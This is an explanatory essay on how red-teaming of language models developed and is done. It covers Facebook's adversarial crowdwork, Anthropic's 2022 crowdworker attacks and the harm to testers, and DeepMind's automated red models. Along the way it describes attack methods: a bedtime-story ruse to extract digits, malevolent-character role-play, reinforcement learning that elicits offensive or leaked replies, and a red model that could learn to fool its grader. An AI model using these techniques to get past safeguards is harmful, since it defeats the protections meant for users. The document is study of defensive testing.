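# Red-teaming at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind: how it became a release step, and how much was owed to the people hired

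## What is red-teaming of a language model, and what preceded it?

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately probing it for harmful or unsafe behavior so that its developer can measure the faults and fix them. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it continue a passage, answer a question or hold a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their makers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now treat red-teaming as a release step, routinely testing each model before it goes to users. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" unless they had come from the military or cybersecurity, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025).

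At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. One challenge, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, was to make a model give away a fake credit card number. Suppose a tester asks for the number and the model declines. She then asks for a bedtime story in which a wizard opens a door by reciting sixteen digits, and checks whether the digits are the right ones. If they are, she records the exact wording, so the developer has a specific fault to repair and anyone can try the same story again afterward. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Anthropic's first long account of the practice, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) include the repair in their definition of red-teaming, in which testers probe the model and the developer then updates it.

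A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Every model faces the same test, so the scores are comparable, but the test can only find faults that its makers thought of beforehand. A red-teamer chooses the next question based on the last reply. The two methods can give different results for the same model. Anthropic's researchers had found on fixed tests that a model became less harmful when they put examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation in front of the user's message. But when Ganguli and colleagues had people attack such models, the models were not significantly harder to break than those without the examples. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) recommends human testers above all where no reliable benchmark exists yet, and describes how the testers' findings are then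 used to build automated tests.

Red-teaming is harder to distinguish from a test of dangerous capabilities. A capability test measures what a model can do when it cooperates, for instance whether it can plan a laboratory procedure that would be beyond most people. Red-teaming in the strict sense tests whether the model will do something its developer meant to prevent. OpenAI mixes the two. Ahmad and colleagues count as red-teaming the work of scientists who assessed how well the o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. OpenAI also sometimes gives testers a version of a model from before it added any safety measures, and testing that version can't show how well those measures work.

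In computer security, a red team tries to get inside a network or a building as a real attacker would. Someone who red-teams a chatbot normally doesn't break into anything and may need only the text box that every customer has. CSET reports that some experts find this closer to stress-testing software than to hacking. The security meaning still applies to AI companies, since a thief can steal a model and a saboteur can corrupt its training data, but these attacks target the systems around the conversation. The term has never had a settled meaning. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises, including OpenAI's on GPT-4 and Anthropic's on Claude, and found no agreement on their purpose, what they tested or what the company should do with the results. Readers therefore learn little from a company's statement that it "red-teamed" its model unless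 it also gives these details.

### Where the word came from

The term comes from war games. Majumdar and colleagues trace the color to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. In American Cold War exercises, red stood for the Soviet Union, and Feffer and colleagues date the US military's formal use of "red team" to the 1960s at the latest. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. The military used the term for more than attacks. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, applied it to surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates who criticize a plan, and panels that supply independent judgment. The report treated attacks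 on computer systems as one setting for surrogate adversaries. AI companies mainly adopted the adversary role. Majumdar and colleagues object to this narrowing, arguing that a team that receives a finished model can no longer question whether anyone should have built it.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how criminals and hostile states might exploit AI, proposed red-teaming AI systems well before the practice became common. It acknowledged that the method came from cybersecurity and the military. It left open how far the skills needed to undermine an AI system overlap with those needed to build one. If the overlap is large, a laboratory can red-team with its existing staff; otherwise it must find people elsewhere.

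### How developers build and grade a chat model

A newly trained language model imitates its training text, good and bad. A developer can steer it to some degree through the prompt, the text given to the model, by placing instructions or sample conversations ahead of the user's words. Changing the model itself takes further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that matters most here, people see two replies to the same message and choose the better or less harmful one. The developer uses many such choices to train a preference model, a separate program that scores replies, and then adjusts the chat model by trial and reward until its replies score highly.

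Red-teaming supplies the comparisons used to train a preference model to recognize harm. It also creates a problem, which Ganguli and colleagues describe, because a model can be harmless by refusing to help with anything. They therefore trained their preference models on helpfulness as well as harmlessness.

A classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as offensive and inoffensive. Developers use classifiers to filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and as graders to judge whether an attack worked. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce harmful behavior, and it depends on the grader as well as on the model being tested, called the target model. People write the prompts in manual red-teaming, while another language model, called the red model, writes them in automated red-teaming. The testers may be employees, paid crowdworkers from an online marketplace,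 or domain experts, who are chosen for their knowledge of a field such as biology or law. Red-teaming by people who do not work for the developer is called external red-teaming.

After these tests the developer may publish a system card, a document that reports the tests, the risks and the safeguards (trained refusals, filters and account monitoring). OpenAI has described its red-teaming in the cards for GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1, among others. System cards are a main source for any history of red-teaming, but companies write them about their own products. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, researchers at Microsoft, point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that the little the public knows about the work comes from Silicon Valley's own promotional material.

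### Facebook's two experiments

The closest academic forerunners of the laboratories' programs came from Facebook AI Research. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues wanted a classifier that would still recognize offensive messages when people tried to evade it. They took the name and the idea from a secure-programming contest, by way of an earlier adaptation to language software. They also cited the adversarial attacks that had led Microsoft to shut down its chatbot Tay.

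The researchers targeted a classifier that they had first trained on a public collection of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They asked crowdworkers to write messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier would mark as safe. "Offensive" meant not acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone you had just met online. A worker could win up to five points in a round, with two tries at each point. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages, retrained the classifier on them, and asked the workers to beat both the new version and the original. They did this three times. For comparison, they also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat.

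The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 and then to 1.6. Swearing and similar words appeared in 18.2% of the messages written without a classifier to deceive, but in only 1.2% of those from the last round, where workers relied more on negation. Dinan and colleagues compared classifiers by F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) and recall *R* (the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), here on a scale of 0 to 100. A classifier trained on the ordinary offensive messages scored 41.8 on the messages written to deceive, and one trained on the deceptive messages scored 67.6. On the original Wikipedia comments, however, the score dropped from 83.3 to 78.0.

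Workers attacked the final classifier only in a fourth round, when the rules changed and they had to continue a conversation. They did better again, scoring 2.89 points, because a reply such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is offensive only after certain questions. Each repair therefore held against the kind of attack that had prompted it, but a new kind of attack was more successful.

Dinan and colleagues ended by suggesting applying the procedure to programs that generate text. A Facebook team that included Dinan did so the next year in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020). Here the crowdworkers attacked the chatbot itself, which makes the experiment recognizably red-teaming in the present sense. Their instructions were to chat naturally over 14 turns while goading the bot into an unsafe reply, and to mark each reply as safe or as one that a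 smaller or larger part of the population would find unsafe. Three other people then checked the labels. The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD) dataset contains 5,784 conversations, about 5,000 of them for training.

Xu and colleagues used the conversations mainly to train a better classifier, which they used as a filter on both sides of the chat. When it detected something offensive, the bot changed the subject to a randomly chosen safe topic. They set aside 180 conversations for testing and had three people judge each bot's replies. The unfiltered bot, a version of Facebook's BlenderBot, gave acceptable replies 55% of the time, compared with 87.2% with a filter trained on older data and 94.4% with one trained with the BAD data. People who compared the conversations found the filtered bot about as engaging as the unfiltered one.

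The 94.4% measures how the bot handles old attacks. The test conversations came from the same collection effort as the training data, and each bot only had to reply to a conversation that someone else had already steered into trouble. Xu and colleagues had a good reason to turn red-teaming into a fixed benchmark, since it removes differences in the attackers' skill, but it also prevents attackers from adapting to each bot.

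The study's less conspicuous findings were about the workers, who began with obvious profanity that existing classifiers caught easily. When new instructions suggested open questions on sensitive subjects, the bots misbehaved more often. Workers also improved with practice and over the course of a single conversation, and those who succeeded early were more likely to return. These findings were available to anyone who later hired crowdworkers for this, and some had read them. Ganguli and colleagues name Xu's study as one of the two closest to their own, and note that the work on automated red-teaming by Perez and colleagues, also from 2022, started from the BAD conversations.

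Another line of academic research, on adversarial examples, contributed a different kind of attack. Algorithms search for small changes to an input that make a program fail, such as alterations to an image that lead a classifier to mislabel it. Dinan and colleagues explain that this is harder with language because even a small change to a sentence can alter its meaning. The search can still work, and Xu and colleagues cite "universal triggers" that provoke bad output from a language model. Many of the strings that algorithms find look arbitrary to people, so Ganguli and colleagues distinguished them from the attacks they studied. Research on training-data extraction showed that models could leak personal information from their training text, and red-teamers later began looking for such leaks as well as offensive language.

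### Three explanations, and what would count for them

Red-teaming came from war games and crowdwork experiments, and it may have become routine at the three companies through hiring, as people recruited from universities and computer security brought the practice with them. Evidence for this would be named people who had done such work before they joined, and company methods that appeared after they arrived and resembled their earlier work. An impressive list of staff is much weaker evidence, because a company that had already decided to red-team would recruit the same people. The practice could also have spread through publication, since a laboratory could copy the BAD procedure from the paper without employing anyone who wrote it.

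Gillespie and colleagues favor outside pressure as the explanation for red-teaming, arguing that user complaints and critical press coverage fueled it and that companies had financial, reputational and regulatory reasons to set up red teams quickly. If they are right, programs should start or grow soon after a public failure or an official demand, and the subjects of testing should follow what governments ask about. A program that predates the demand is evidence against this explanation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made red-teaming part of federal policy, but OpenAI had used external red-teamers since the launch of its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, so the order cannot have started the practice there, though it may have expanded it. The government has since rescinded the order, so it is also possible to check whether companies then cut back on red-teaming.

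The remaining explanation is that the companies adopted practices from the security industry, where outside testers, written rules for an attack and rewards for reporting faults were already common. Shared vocabulary is poor evidence for this, because it is easier to borrow a term than a procedure. Better evidence would be documents in which a laboratory adopts a specific security practice, or a security team that extends its existing work to language models. The hardest cases will be those in which a security specialist joins a laboratory just after a scandal and sets up a program modeled on a previous job. All three explanations fit such a case, and telling them apart requires knowing when the company decided to test, when the specialist arrived, and what the tests looked like before and after.

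## How do people red-team a model by hand?

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to attack its language models. It then published the instructions, pay rates, statistics and conversations, so outsiders can follow each step of the exercise. Ganguli and colleagues, who ran it, had often been unsure how to proceed even after reading earlier work on red-teaming, and they hoped others would improve on their method.

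Of the workers, 307 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and 17 came from the freelancing site Upwork. Each worker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to make it "behave badly". The instructions suggested topics and discouraged obvious profanity, and the worker wrote a short description of the plan before starting. The assistant gave two replies to each message, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted no more than four turns. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Five conversations made up one paid job, and workers could take more than one job.

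A language model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so a worker who sees two of them has twice as many chances to catch a bad one. Each time a worker chose the worse reply, Anthropic also got a labeled comparison of two replies to the same message. The researchers deliberately let the workers decide what counted as "harmful", so the workers' opinions shaped what Anthropic built from the data.

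### From the workers' choices to a safer model

A worker might ask how to get a colleague blamed for a mistake. The model gives two replies, one offering a plan and the other suggesting owning up, and the worker marks the plan as more harmful. Anthropic used thousands of such pairs to train its preference model, which scored each reply for harmlessness. All the training pairs came from attacks on one large model, which is why that model received 17,739 of the 38,961 attacks.

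The workers attacked four types of model without knowing which type they were attacking. The plain model had one sample conversation in its prompt, just enough to make it answer like a chatbot. The prompted model had fourteen, which showed an assistant being helpful, honest and harmless. The third type used rejection sampling, in which the prompted model generated sixteen replies to each message, the preference model scored them, and the worker saw only the two scored least harmful. The fourth type had gone through RLHF with the same preference model. Rejection sampling needs extra computing time for every reply, whereas most of the computing for RLHF happens during training. Anthropic built each type in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

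The researchers compared the models using the workers' ratings and the preference model. The preference model scored every reply in a conversation, and they kept the lowest score, so one very bad reply gave the whole conversation a low score. By this measure, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no trend with size. Models using rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, but often because they were evasive. The method favors evasive replies because they are rarely the most harmful of the sixteen it chooses from. None of the methods made a model safe. The workers rated about 35% of all attacks as successful, and both rejection sampling and RLHF still let through many harmful replies.

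The finding that RLHF models get harder to break as they get bigger mattered most for Anthropic's later choices, but it is weaker than it first appears. The trend shows up in the preference model's scores but not in the workers' ratings, which had no clear trend with size for any type of model. The RLHF models had been trained to do well on this kind of score, and Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they would expect good results by design. The scores and the workers' ratings broadly agree across the whole dataset, so the trend isn't meaningless, but it is poor evidence that people found the bigger RLHF models harder to break.

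### When has an attack succeeded?

The researchers suspected that workers would disagree about what counts as success, so they tested it. They took 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest RLHF model, and had three other people rate each conversation on the same scale from 0 to 4. To measure agreement they used Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

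κ = (*P* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*)

Here *P* is the share of pairs of ratings that match, and *Pₑ* is the share that would match if people gave ratings at random in the same overall proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.32 across the attacker and the three reviewers. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success (3 or 4) or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating. If raters call half of all attacks successful, a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters agree about three times in four, compared with half the time if they guessed at random. Ganguli and colleagues call their results "poor to fair agreement". An attack success rate of 35% could therefore have been noticeably higher or lower with different judges.

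Low agreement is normal for judgments of this kind. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives an alpha, which can be read much like kappa, of only 0.24 for a safety dataset with 123 ratings per item and 0.27 for a large dataset of toxic comments. So hiring more raters doesn't produce a consensus, and researchers have increasingly asked whether the disagreement itself is informative.

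*Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, found that safety ratings depended on who the raters were much more for some kinds of harm than for others. Safety evaluations often collect three to five ratings per item and average them. The study simulated this by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one demographic group and five from everyone else. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged between 24 and 28 images as biased that other groups marked as safe. For violent and explicit images, the raters' age made no large difference.

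But demographic groups predict individual judgments only roughly. Earlier studies, summarized in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), found that a person's moral values and rating habits predicted safety labels better than demographics did. Data on values is expensive to collect, so demographics are still used as a substitute. The 2026 paper also found that culture mattered even in general safety datasets not designed to provoke cultural disagreement.

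Using language models as judges reduces disagreement over safety labels but doesn't remove it. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the samples, a lower rate than people had shown in earlier studies. Even models from the same family disagreed.

### Who attacks, and what they miss

About 50 of the workers produced some 80% of Anthropic's attacks, and some workers were much better at attacking than others. This could have distorted the comparison between models if the best attackers got one type of model more often. Ganguli and colleagues checked by fitting a statistical model that gave each worker a separate baseline and accounted for how harmful the attack's stated aim was. The main results held. But the dataset still mostly reflects what that small group thought of trying, which the check can't correct.

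Paying by the set made this worse. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, so a fast worker earned more per hour than a careful one. Some wrote a fill-in-the-blank request for an insult and submitted it repeatedly with small changes. These attacks count toward the total of 38,961 but add little information.

Anthropic also did not know what expertise its workers had. Some asked for instructions for making weapons or drugs, and neither they nor the researchers could necessarily tell whether the answers would work. None of the workers tried to get the models to write malicious code, although the models' training data included computer code. In informal tests, a few Anthropic employees who knew the models well found successful attacks that were missing from the workers' tens of thousands of paid attempts, such as asking the model to play a malevolent character.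 The researchers had kept the workers' instructions open-ended to encourage creativity, and they admitted that they did not know how much direction to give.

The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per conversation. Engineers' time and computing raised the total at least tenfold. Anthropic published the data partly because few others could afford to collect it. The researchers saw risks in publishing, since someone could use the conversations to train a deliberately harmful model, and critics could pick out the worst examples to embarrass the company. In addition, 916 attacks sought personal information. One address they checked turned out to be the model's invention, but they still removed every conversation their filter matched. They asked academics and people at three other companies for advice, yet felt they had made the decision "in a vacuum".

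Anyone who reuses red-teaming data also adopts its definition of harm, which in the case of Anthropic's data was never written down. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), based on interviews with practitioners, found that the categories in two other popular datasets limited what their users went on to look for.

Developers have since become more selective about their testers. OpenAI looks for domain knowledge or experience in adversarial testing, according to Ahmad and colleagues. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 testers to a later exercise, mostly through a public application that one of its own models graded for effort, skill and ethics. Other organizers have been less selective. In late 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and NIST, the US standards institute, let any adult US resident enter the qualifying round of a red-teaming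 exercise on three models. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes that event and a challenge in Singapore that tested for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

According to *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI in real use, experts tend to find deep vulnerabilities and sophisticated misuse, while members of the public tend to find everyday failures that experts don't anticipate, such as a model that breaks down in another culture or dialect. Outside technical subjects, company staff are a poor substitute for either group. Majumdar and colleagues note that most employees who red-team have little training in language, history, law or ethics, and that most testing is still in English.

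Expertise also has limits. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China. One worked on a therapy chatbot trained with advice from psychologists. The psychologists' clinical questionnaires were sound, but users grew confused or impatient when a chatbot sent them. The psychologists knew therapy but not how people behave with a chatbot, which ordinary users could have shown them.

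There is still no agreed way to put a red team together. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) groups manual studies by size, from fewer than 100 testers to more than 1,000, with Anthropic's in between. Some studies, including Anthropic's, had people work alone, and others used teams. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a team's composition and instructions can significantly change what it finds, and it is unclear whether red-teaming gives reproducible results. The report also warns that a team's failure to find a problem doesn't show that the risk is low.

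### What the work does to the testers

Choosing testers who have experienced the harm they are testing for worsens this trade-off. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people from a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Such testers are better at noticing the harm and probably more exposed to it. Researchers have barely studied the psychological effects of this work.

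Most of what they do know comes from content moderators, who review posts for social media companies. Some developed post-traumatic stress disorder, and the symptoms could last long after the job ended. Red-teamers read similar material, but they also have to produce it. Gillespie and colleagues point out that a good red-teamer must think like a harasser, and that doing the job well means producing and reading worse and worse text.

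Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that this active part is a danger in itself. Among American veterans, those who had killed had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than others, even after researchers allowed for how much violence they had seen. Testers know that a chatbot can't be hurt, but people in a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments also knew that the character they were giving electric shocks to was artificial, and they still showed physical signs of stress. These signs were weaker when the character communicated only by text. The comparison with killing is a stretch. The text-only result is closer to red-teaming, although it covers a single session rather than months of work.

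For *AURA* (2024), Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who worked with harmful content in mid-2023, including nine red-teamers, and interviewed 22. Interviewees described intrusive thoughts, a heightened sense of threat and "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own values. Some felt worse about themselves the better they were at making a model misbehave. Among everyone surveyed, people with more weekly exposure slept worse (a correlation of 0.36), though nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average. The red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on such content, while most of those surveyed spent 30 to 40. Nine volunteers, some of whom also did other content work, are too few to show how common this harm is among red-teamers.

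Anthropic had tried to prevent this in 2022. Before starting, the researchers interviewed people who had been responsible for the safety of content moderators at large technology companies, and they copied much of the advice:

- The instructions warned workers about the content, and let attackers choose their own topics and avoid any that upset them.
- The researchers recommended breaks, time limits and switching to less unpleasant jobs in between.
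- Reviewers, who had to read other people's attacks, could preview a conversation and skip it.
- The researchers limited reviewing to the Upwork group, paid it by the hour at $20 or more, and kept in daily contact through a shared chat channel.

The researchers therefore gave the strongest protections to the reviewers, whose work they considered riskier because the reviewers had not written the attacks themselves. The Mechanical Turk workers, who wrote most of the attacks, were still on piece rates. Ganguli and colleagues also asked the reviewers how the work made them feel, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for "afraid" and 1.73 for "attentive", and several reviewers wrote that they enjoyed the job. This evidence is encouraging but thin, since it consists of 49 optional responses from 15 people, collected through a channel that the researchers ran.

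Companies elsewhere have not caught up with even these measures. Most of those that Ren and colleagues heard about offered no formal psychological support, and testers looked after each other or kept quiet. The work often went to people with little power to refuse it, such as interns and recent graduates. One interviewee said that managers at her company had gradually shifted the job of checking AI-generated pornography from men to women, after men complained about how it affected them. Only two of the 17 interviewees were women and all 17 worked in China, so these accounts are weak evidence about conditions at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

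Pendse and colleagues also suggest borrowing from other professions. Actors have routines for stepping out of a role, and red-teamers could similarly use a separate account for attacks and talk afterward about how it felt to succeed. War photographers track their exposure to distressing images as if it were radiation. One study of content moderators linked lower distress to talking with colleagues and to having support services available, but found no significant link with using those services. Many red-teamers are contractors without health insurance from the company, and confidentiality agreements discourage them from talking. Nobody has yet tested these ideas on red-teamers.

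Another way to protect people is to give them less of the work. One red-teamer interviewed for *AURA* preferred attacks from a prepared list because it was a relief not to have thought of them. Programs can also write the attacks, but Pendse and colleagues warn that this may leave human testers with the strange and extreme material that programs can't yet produce.

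## How does one language model red-team another?

In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT appeared, DeepMind published a method of red-teaming in which a language model writes the attacks. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) begins with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked the one that users found. Paid testers make such oversights less likely, but every question they write costs money, which limits the number and variety of questions.

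The method is a loop of three programs:

1. The red model writes a question.
2. The target model answers it.
3. The red-team classifier reads both and estimates the probability that the answer is offensive. An estimate of 0.5 or more counts as a failure.

The target was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a chatbot that DeepMind made from its 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher by putting a hand-written prompt in front of each conversation. The red model was also Gopher, with a different prompt. The classifier was a much smaller version of Gopher that the researchers trained on Facebook's BAD conversations. In one exchange, the red model asked the chatbot which superpower it would choose, and the chatbot picked invisibility because it would be useful for spying on people. The classifier flagged 46.3% of the replies that mentioned invisibility.

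Using one model as both the red model and the target helps the developer. The red model was trained on the same text as the target, so it can generate questions about things the target has memorized. Outsiders who attack a commercial chatbot rarely have a copy of the model, and companies usually limit how many messages outsiders can send.

### Four ways of writing the questions

Perez and colleagues tried four ways of generating questions with the red model. The simplest, zero-shot generation, uses a prompt without examples. The researchers gave Gopher the heading "List of questions to ask someone:" followed by the number 1, and had it continue the list until they had 500,000 different questions. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%. Writing a prompt for a new kind of harm usually took a few minutes. Anthropic paid its crowdworkers about $1.50 per conversation,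 and at that rate half a million attempts would have cost about $750,000, although those conversations ran to several turns.

Few-shot generation adds five of the zero-shot questions to the prompt as examples. The researchers drew them at random, favoring questions that had worked. The chance of drawing a question was proportional to *e*^(*r*/*T*), where *r* is the classifier's estimate for the reply and *T* is a setting they fixed at 0.1. A question that scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as one that scored 0.1.

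Supervised learning changes the red model itself. The researchers trained it further on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies, going through them only once so that the questions it wrote would stay varied.

In reinforcement learning, the red model writes a question, the target answers, and the red model receives a reward of −log(1 − *r*). An estimate of 0.5 earns 0.7 and an estimate of 0.99 earns 4.6. Text without a question mark earns −3. The aim is to raise the average harmfulness E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] of the replies *y* to the red model's questions *x*. Training for this alone tends to end with a model that asks its single best question again and again, so the researchers added a penalty and minimized

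loss = (1 − α) × *L* + α × KL(*p*, *p*₀)

*L* is the reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the reward rises. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the red model's next-word probabilities, *p*, have moved from *p*₀, its probabilities before this training. Raising the weight α, which lies between 0 and 1, keeps the red model closer to the varied questions it started with but makes the reward count for less.

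The table compares the methods. The last column, Self-BLEU, measures how much each question's wording overlaps with that of other questions from the same method, so a higher number means more repetition.

| Source of the questions | Replies flagged as offensive | Questions flagged as offensive | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
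| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| People (BAD dataset) | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

The 42.3% failure rate was about eleven times the rate for zero-shot generation, but 78% of the questions in that run contained the word "invisible". The chatbot behaves badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, and the red model kept generating versions of that question, although a developer needs to learn about the problem only once. The penalty delayed this collapse into repetition but didn't prevent it, and DeepMind probably learned less per question from this setting than from any other, even though it produced the most failures.

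*No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated the experiment on a small scale, with a red model based on GPT-2 Large, and found a similar pattern. Offensive replies rose from 1.67% with zero-shot questions to 68.91% with the most successful reinforcement learning, while Self-BLEU, which measures how similar the questions are to one another, rose from 37 to 59. The result depended heavily on the starting point. When reinforcement learning started from a model trained only on zero-shot questions, just 4.15% of replies were offensive.

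The comparison with people gives the red model an advantage. Perez and colleagues conclude that with α = 0.4 it wrote questions about as difficult and varied as those of the paid attackers. But the red model had been trained against Gopher directly, while the attackers had written their questions for Facebook's chatbots and had never seen Gopher. Their questions were also just the opening lines of longer conversations, in which the real provocation could come later. There is firmer evidence that the two sources produced different questions. The people's questions were themselves offensive about twice as often as those from any of the red model's methods in the table. Of the 100 phrases that most often marked an offensive reply from Gopher, 37 appeared nowhere in the BAD data.

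### Other harms, and what to do about them

The same loop can test for other harms if the researchers replace the classifier. To find leaked training text, Perez and colleagues searched the replies to the half-million zero-shot questions for any run of 13 words that also occurred in Gopher's training data, and found 1,709 such replies. Some copied harmless text, such as a few lines of Emily Dickinson, but one copied a user's reading preferences from a blog post. In 821 of the 1,709, the copied passage occurred only once in the training data, so a model can repeat even text that is rare in its training data.

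With a prompt that asked for questions about phone numbers, they collected 100,000 questions, and 3,206 of the chatbot's replies contained a phone number. Of the 2,790 different numbers, 479 came from the training data. These included some private cell phone numbers and about 200 helplines, which the chatbot sometimes gave in the wrong context. Similar tests turned up a possibly genuine Social Security number but only one home address, which was invented. These counts are more trustworthy than the counts of offensive replies because each number can be checked exactly against the training data.

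Some harms show up only across many replies. The red model wrote a list of groups of people and a set of question templates, and the researchers combined them to see which groups the chatbot insulted most. The chatbot spoke worse of white men than of Sufi Muslims, which the researchers attributed to its prompt. The list also included gnomes and people who like brunch, so the researchers recommended using the method only to find candidates for a person to review. Offensive replies became more common as conversations between the two models went on, and one offensive reply made the next more likely.

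Each kind of failure suggests a repair. The chatbot often told a joke about dyslexic people that occurred 546 times in the training data and could be deleted from it. Perez and colleagues also suggest blocking certain phrases, adding better examples to the prompt, and training the model to make its harmful replies less likely. They left that training to later work, so the 2022 method does much more to find failures than to repair them.

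### How many of the 18,444 were real?

The count depends on the classifier, which agreed with the human labels on 84.5% of the BAD test data. Suppose, as an illustration, that it catches every offensive reply and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If *N* of the 500,000 replies are truly offensive, then

*N* + 0.01 × (500,000 − *N*) = 18,444

and *N* is about 13,600. The other 4,900 or so, about a quarter of the total, are false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, more than half of the 18,444 would be false alarms. The cause is that harmless replies are so common that a small error rate among them produces a large number of errors.

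The false alarm rate on these replies can't be higher than about 3.7%, since the classifier flagged only 3.7% of them. That is much lower than its 15.5% error rate on the BAD data, whose conversations come from people trying to cause trouble and are harder to judge. An unreliable classifier also misses some offensive replies. Lowering the threshold for calling a reply offensive would catch more of them but would also raise more false alarms. Perez and colleagues advise having people or other classifiers check what a weak classifier flags.

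They also found that the classifier had learned to judge messages partly by position. In the BAD conversations the person always spoke first, so messages in odd-numbered positions were 3.5 times as likely to be offensive. The red model's questions always came first, so the classifier overestimated how offensive they were. When the researchers put "Hello" before each question to shift its position, the share flagged fell by a factor of 3.5. They found the bias because they were comparing questions with replies, and a bias affecting both equally would have been harder to notice.

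Reinforcement learning may well make false alarms more common, because the red model earns the same reward for a false alarm as for a real failure and so can learn to elicit replies that fool the classifier. If the rate stayed at 1% of harmless replies, false alarms would make up only a tiny part of the 42.3%.

A low count of harmful replies is not reassuring either, unless the questions were the right ones. When zero-shot questions elicit no harmful replies, Perez and colleagues take this as evidence of low risk for questions of that kind. A hate speech classifier will not detect misinformation, and someone has to think of misinformation as a possible harm before building a classifier for it.

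### Getting both success and variety

In late 2024, automated red-teaming still tended either to repeat attacks already known to work or to write new ones that failed, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid this by splitting the job in two. A language model first writes a long list of different goals, which don't have to work as attacks. Reinforcement learning then trains a red-teaming model to achieve them.

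The language model writes each goal as an instruction, along with a criterion for grading replies. For the harmless goal of getting a model to recommend daily exercise, the criterion is "urges daily exercise". During training, another model is asked whether the reply meets the criterion, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes the reward. OpenAI calls this a rule-based reward. Adding a goal takes only a new sentence, whereas DeepMind had needed a classifier trained on thousands of labeled conversations for a single type of harm.

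The multi-step part deals with repetition. The red model makes several attempts at the same goal, sees the earlier ones and whether they succeeded, and earns more for an attempt that differs from them. To measure difference, the researchers turn each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar texts lie close together. They then remove the part of the embedding that reflects the goal. Without this step the red model could get credit for changing the subject while using the same trick. The full reward is a product:

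*R* = *R*(success) × *R*(example) × *R*(variety) × *R*(length)

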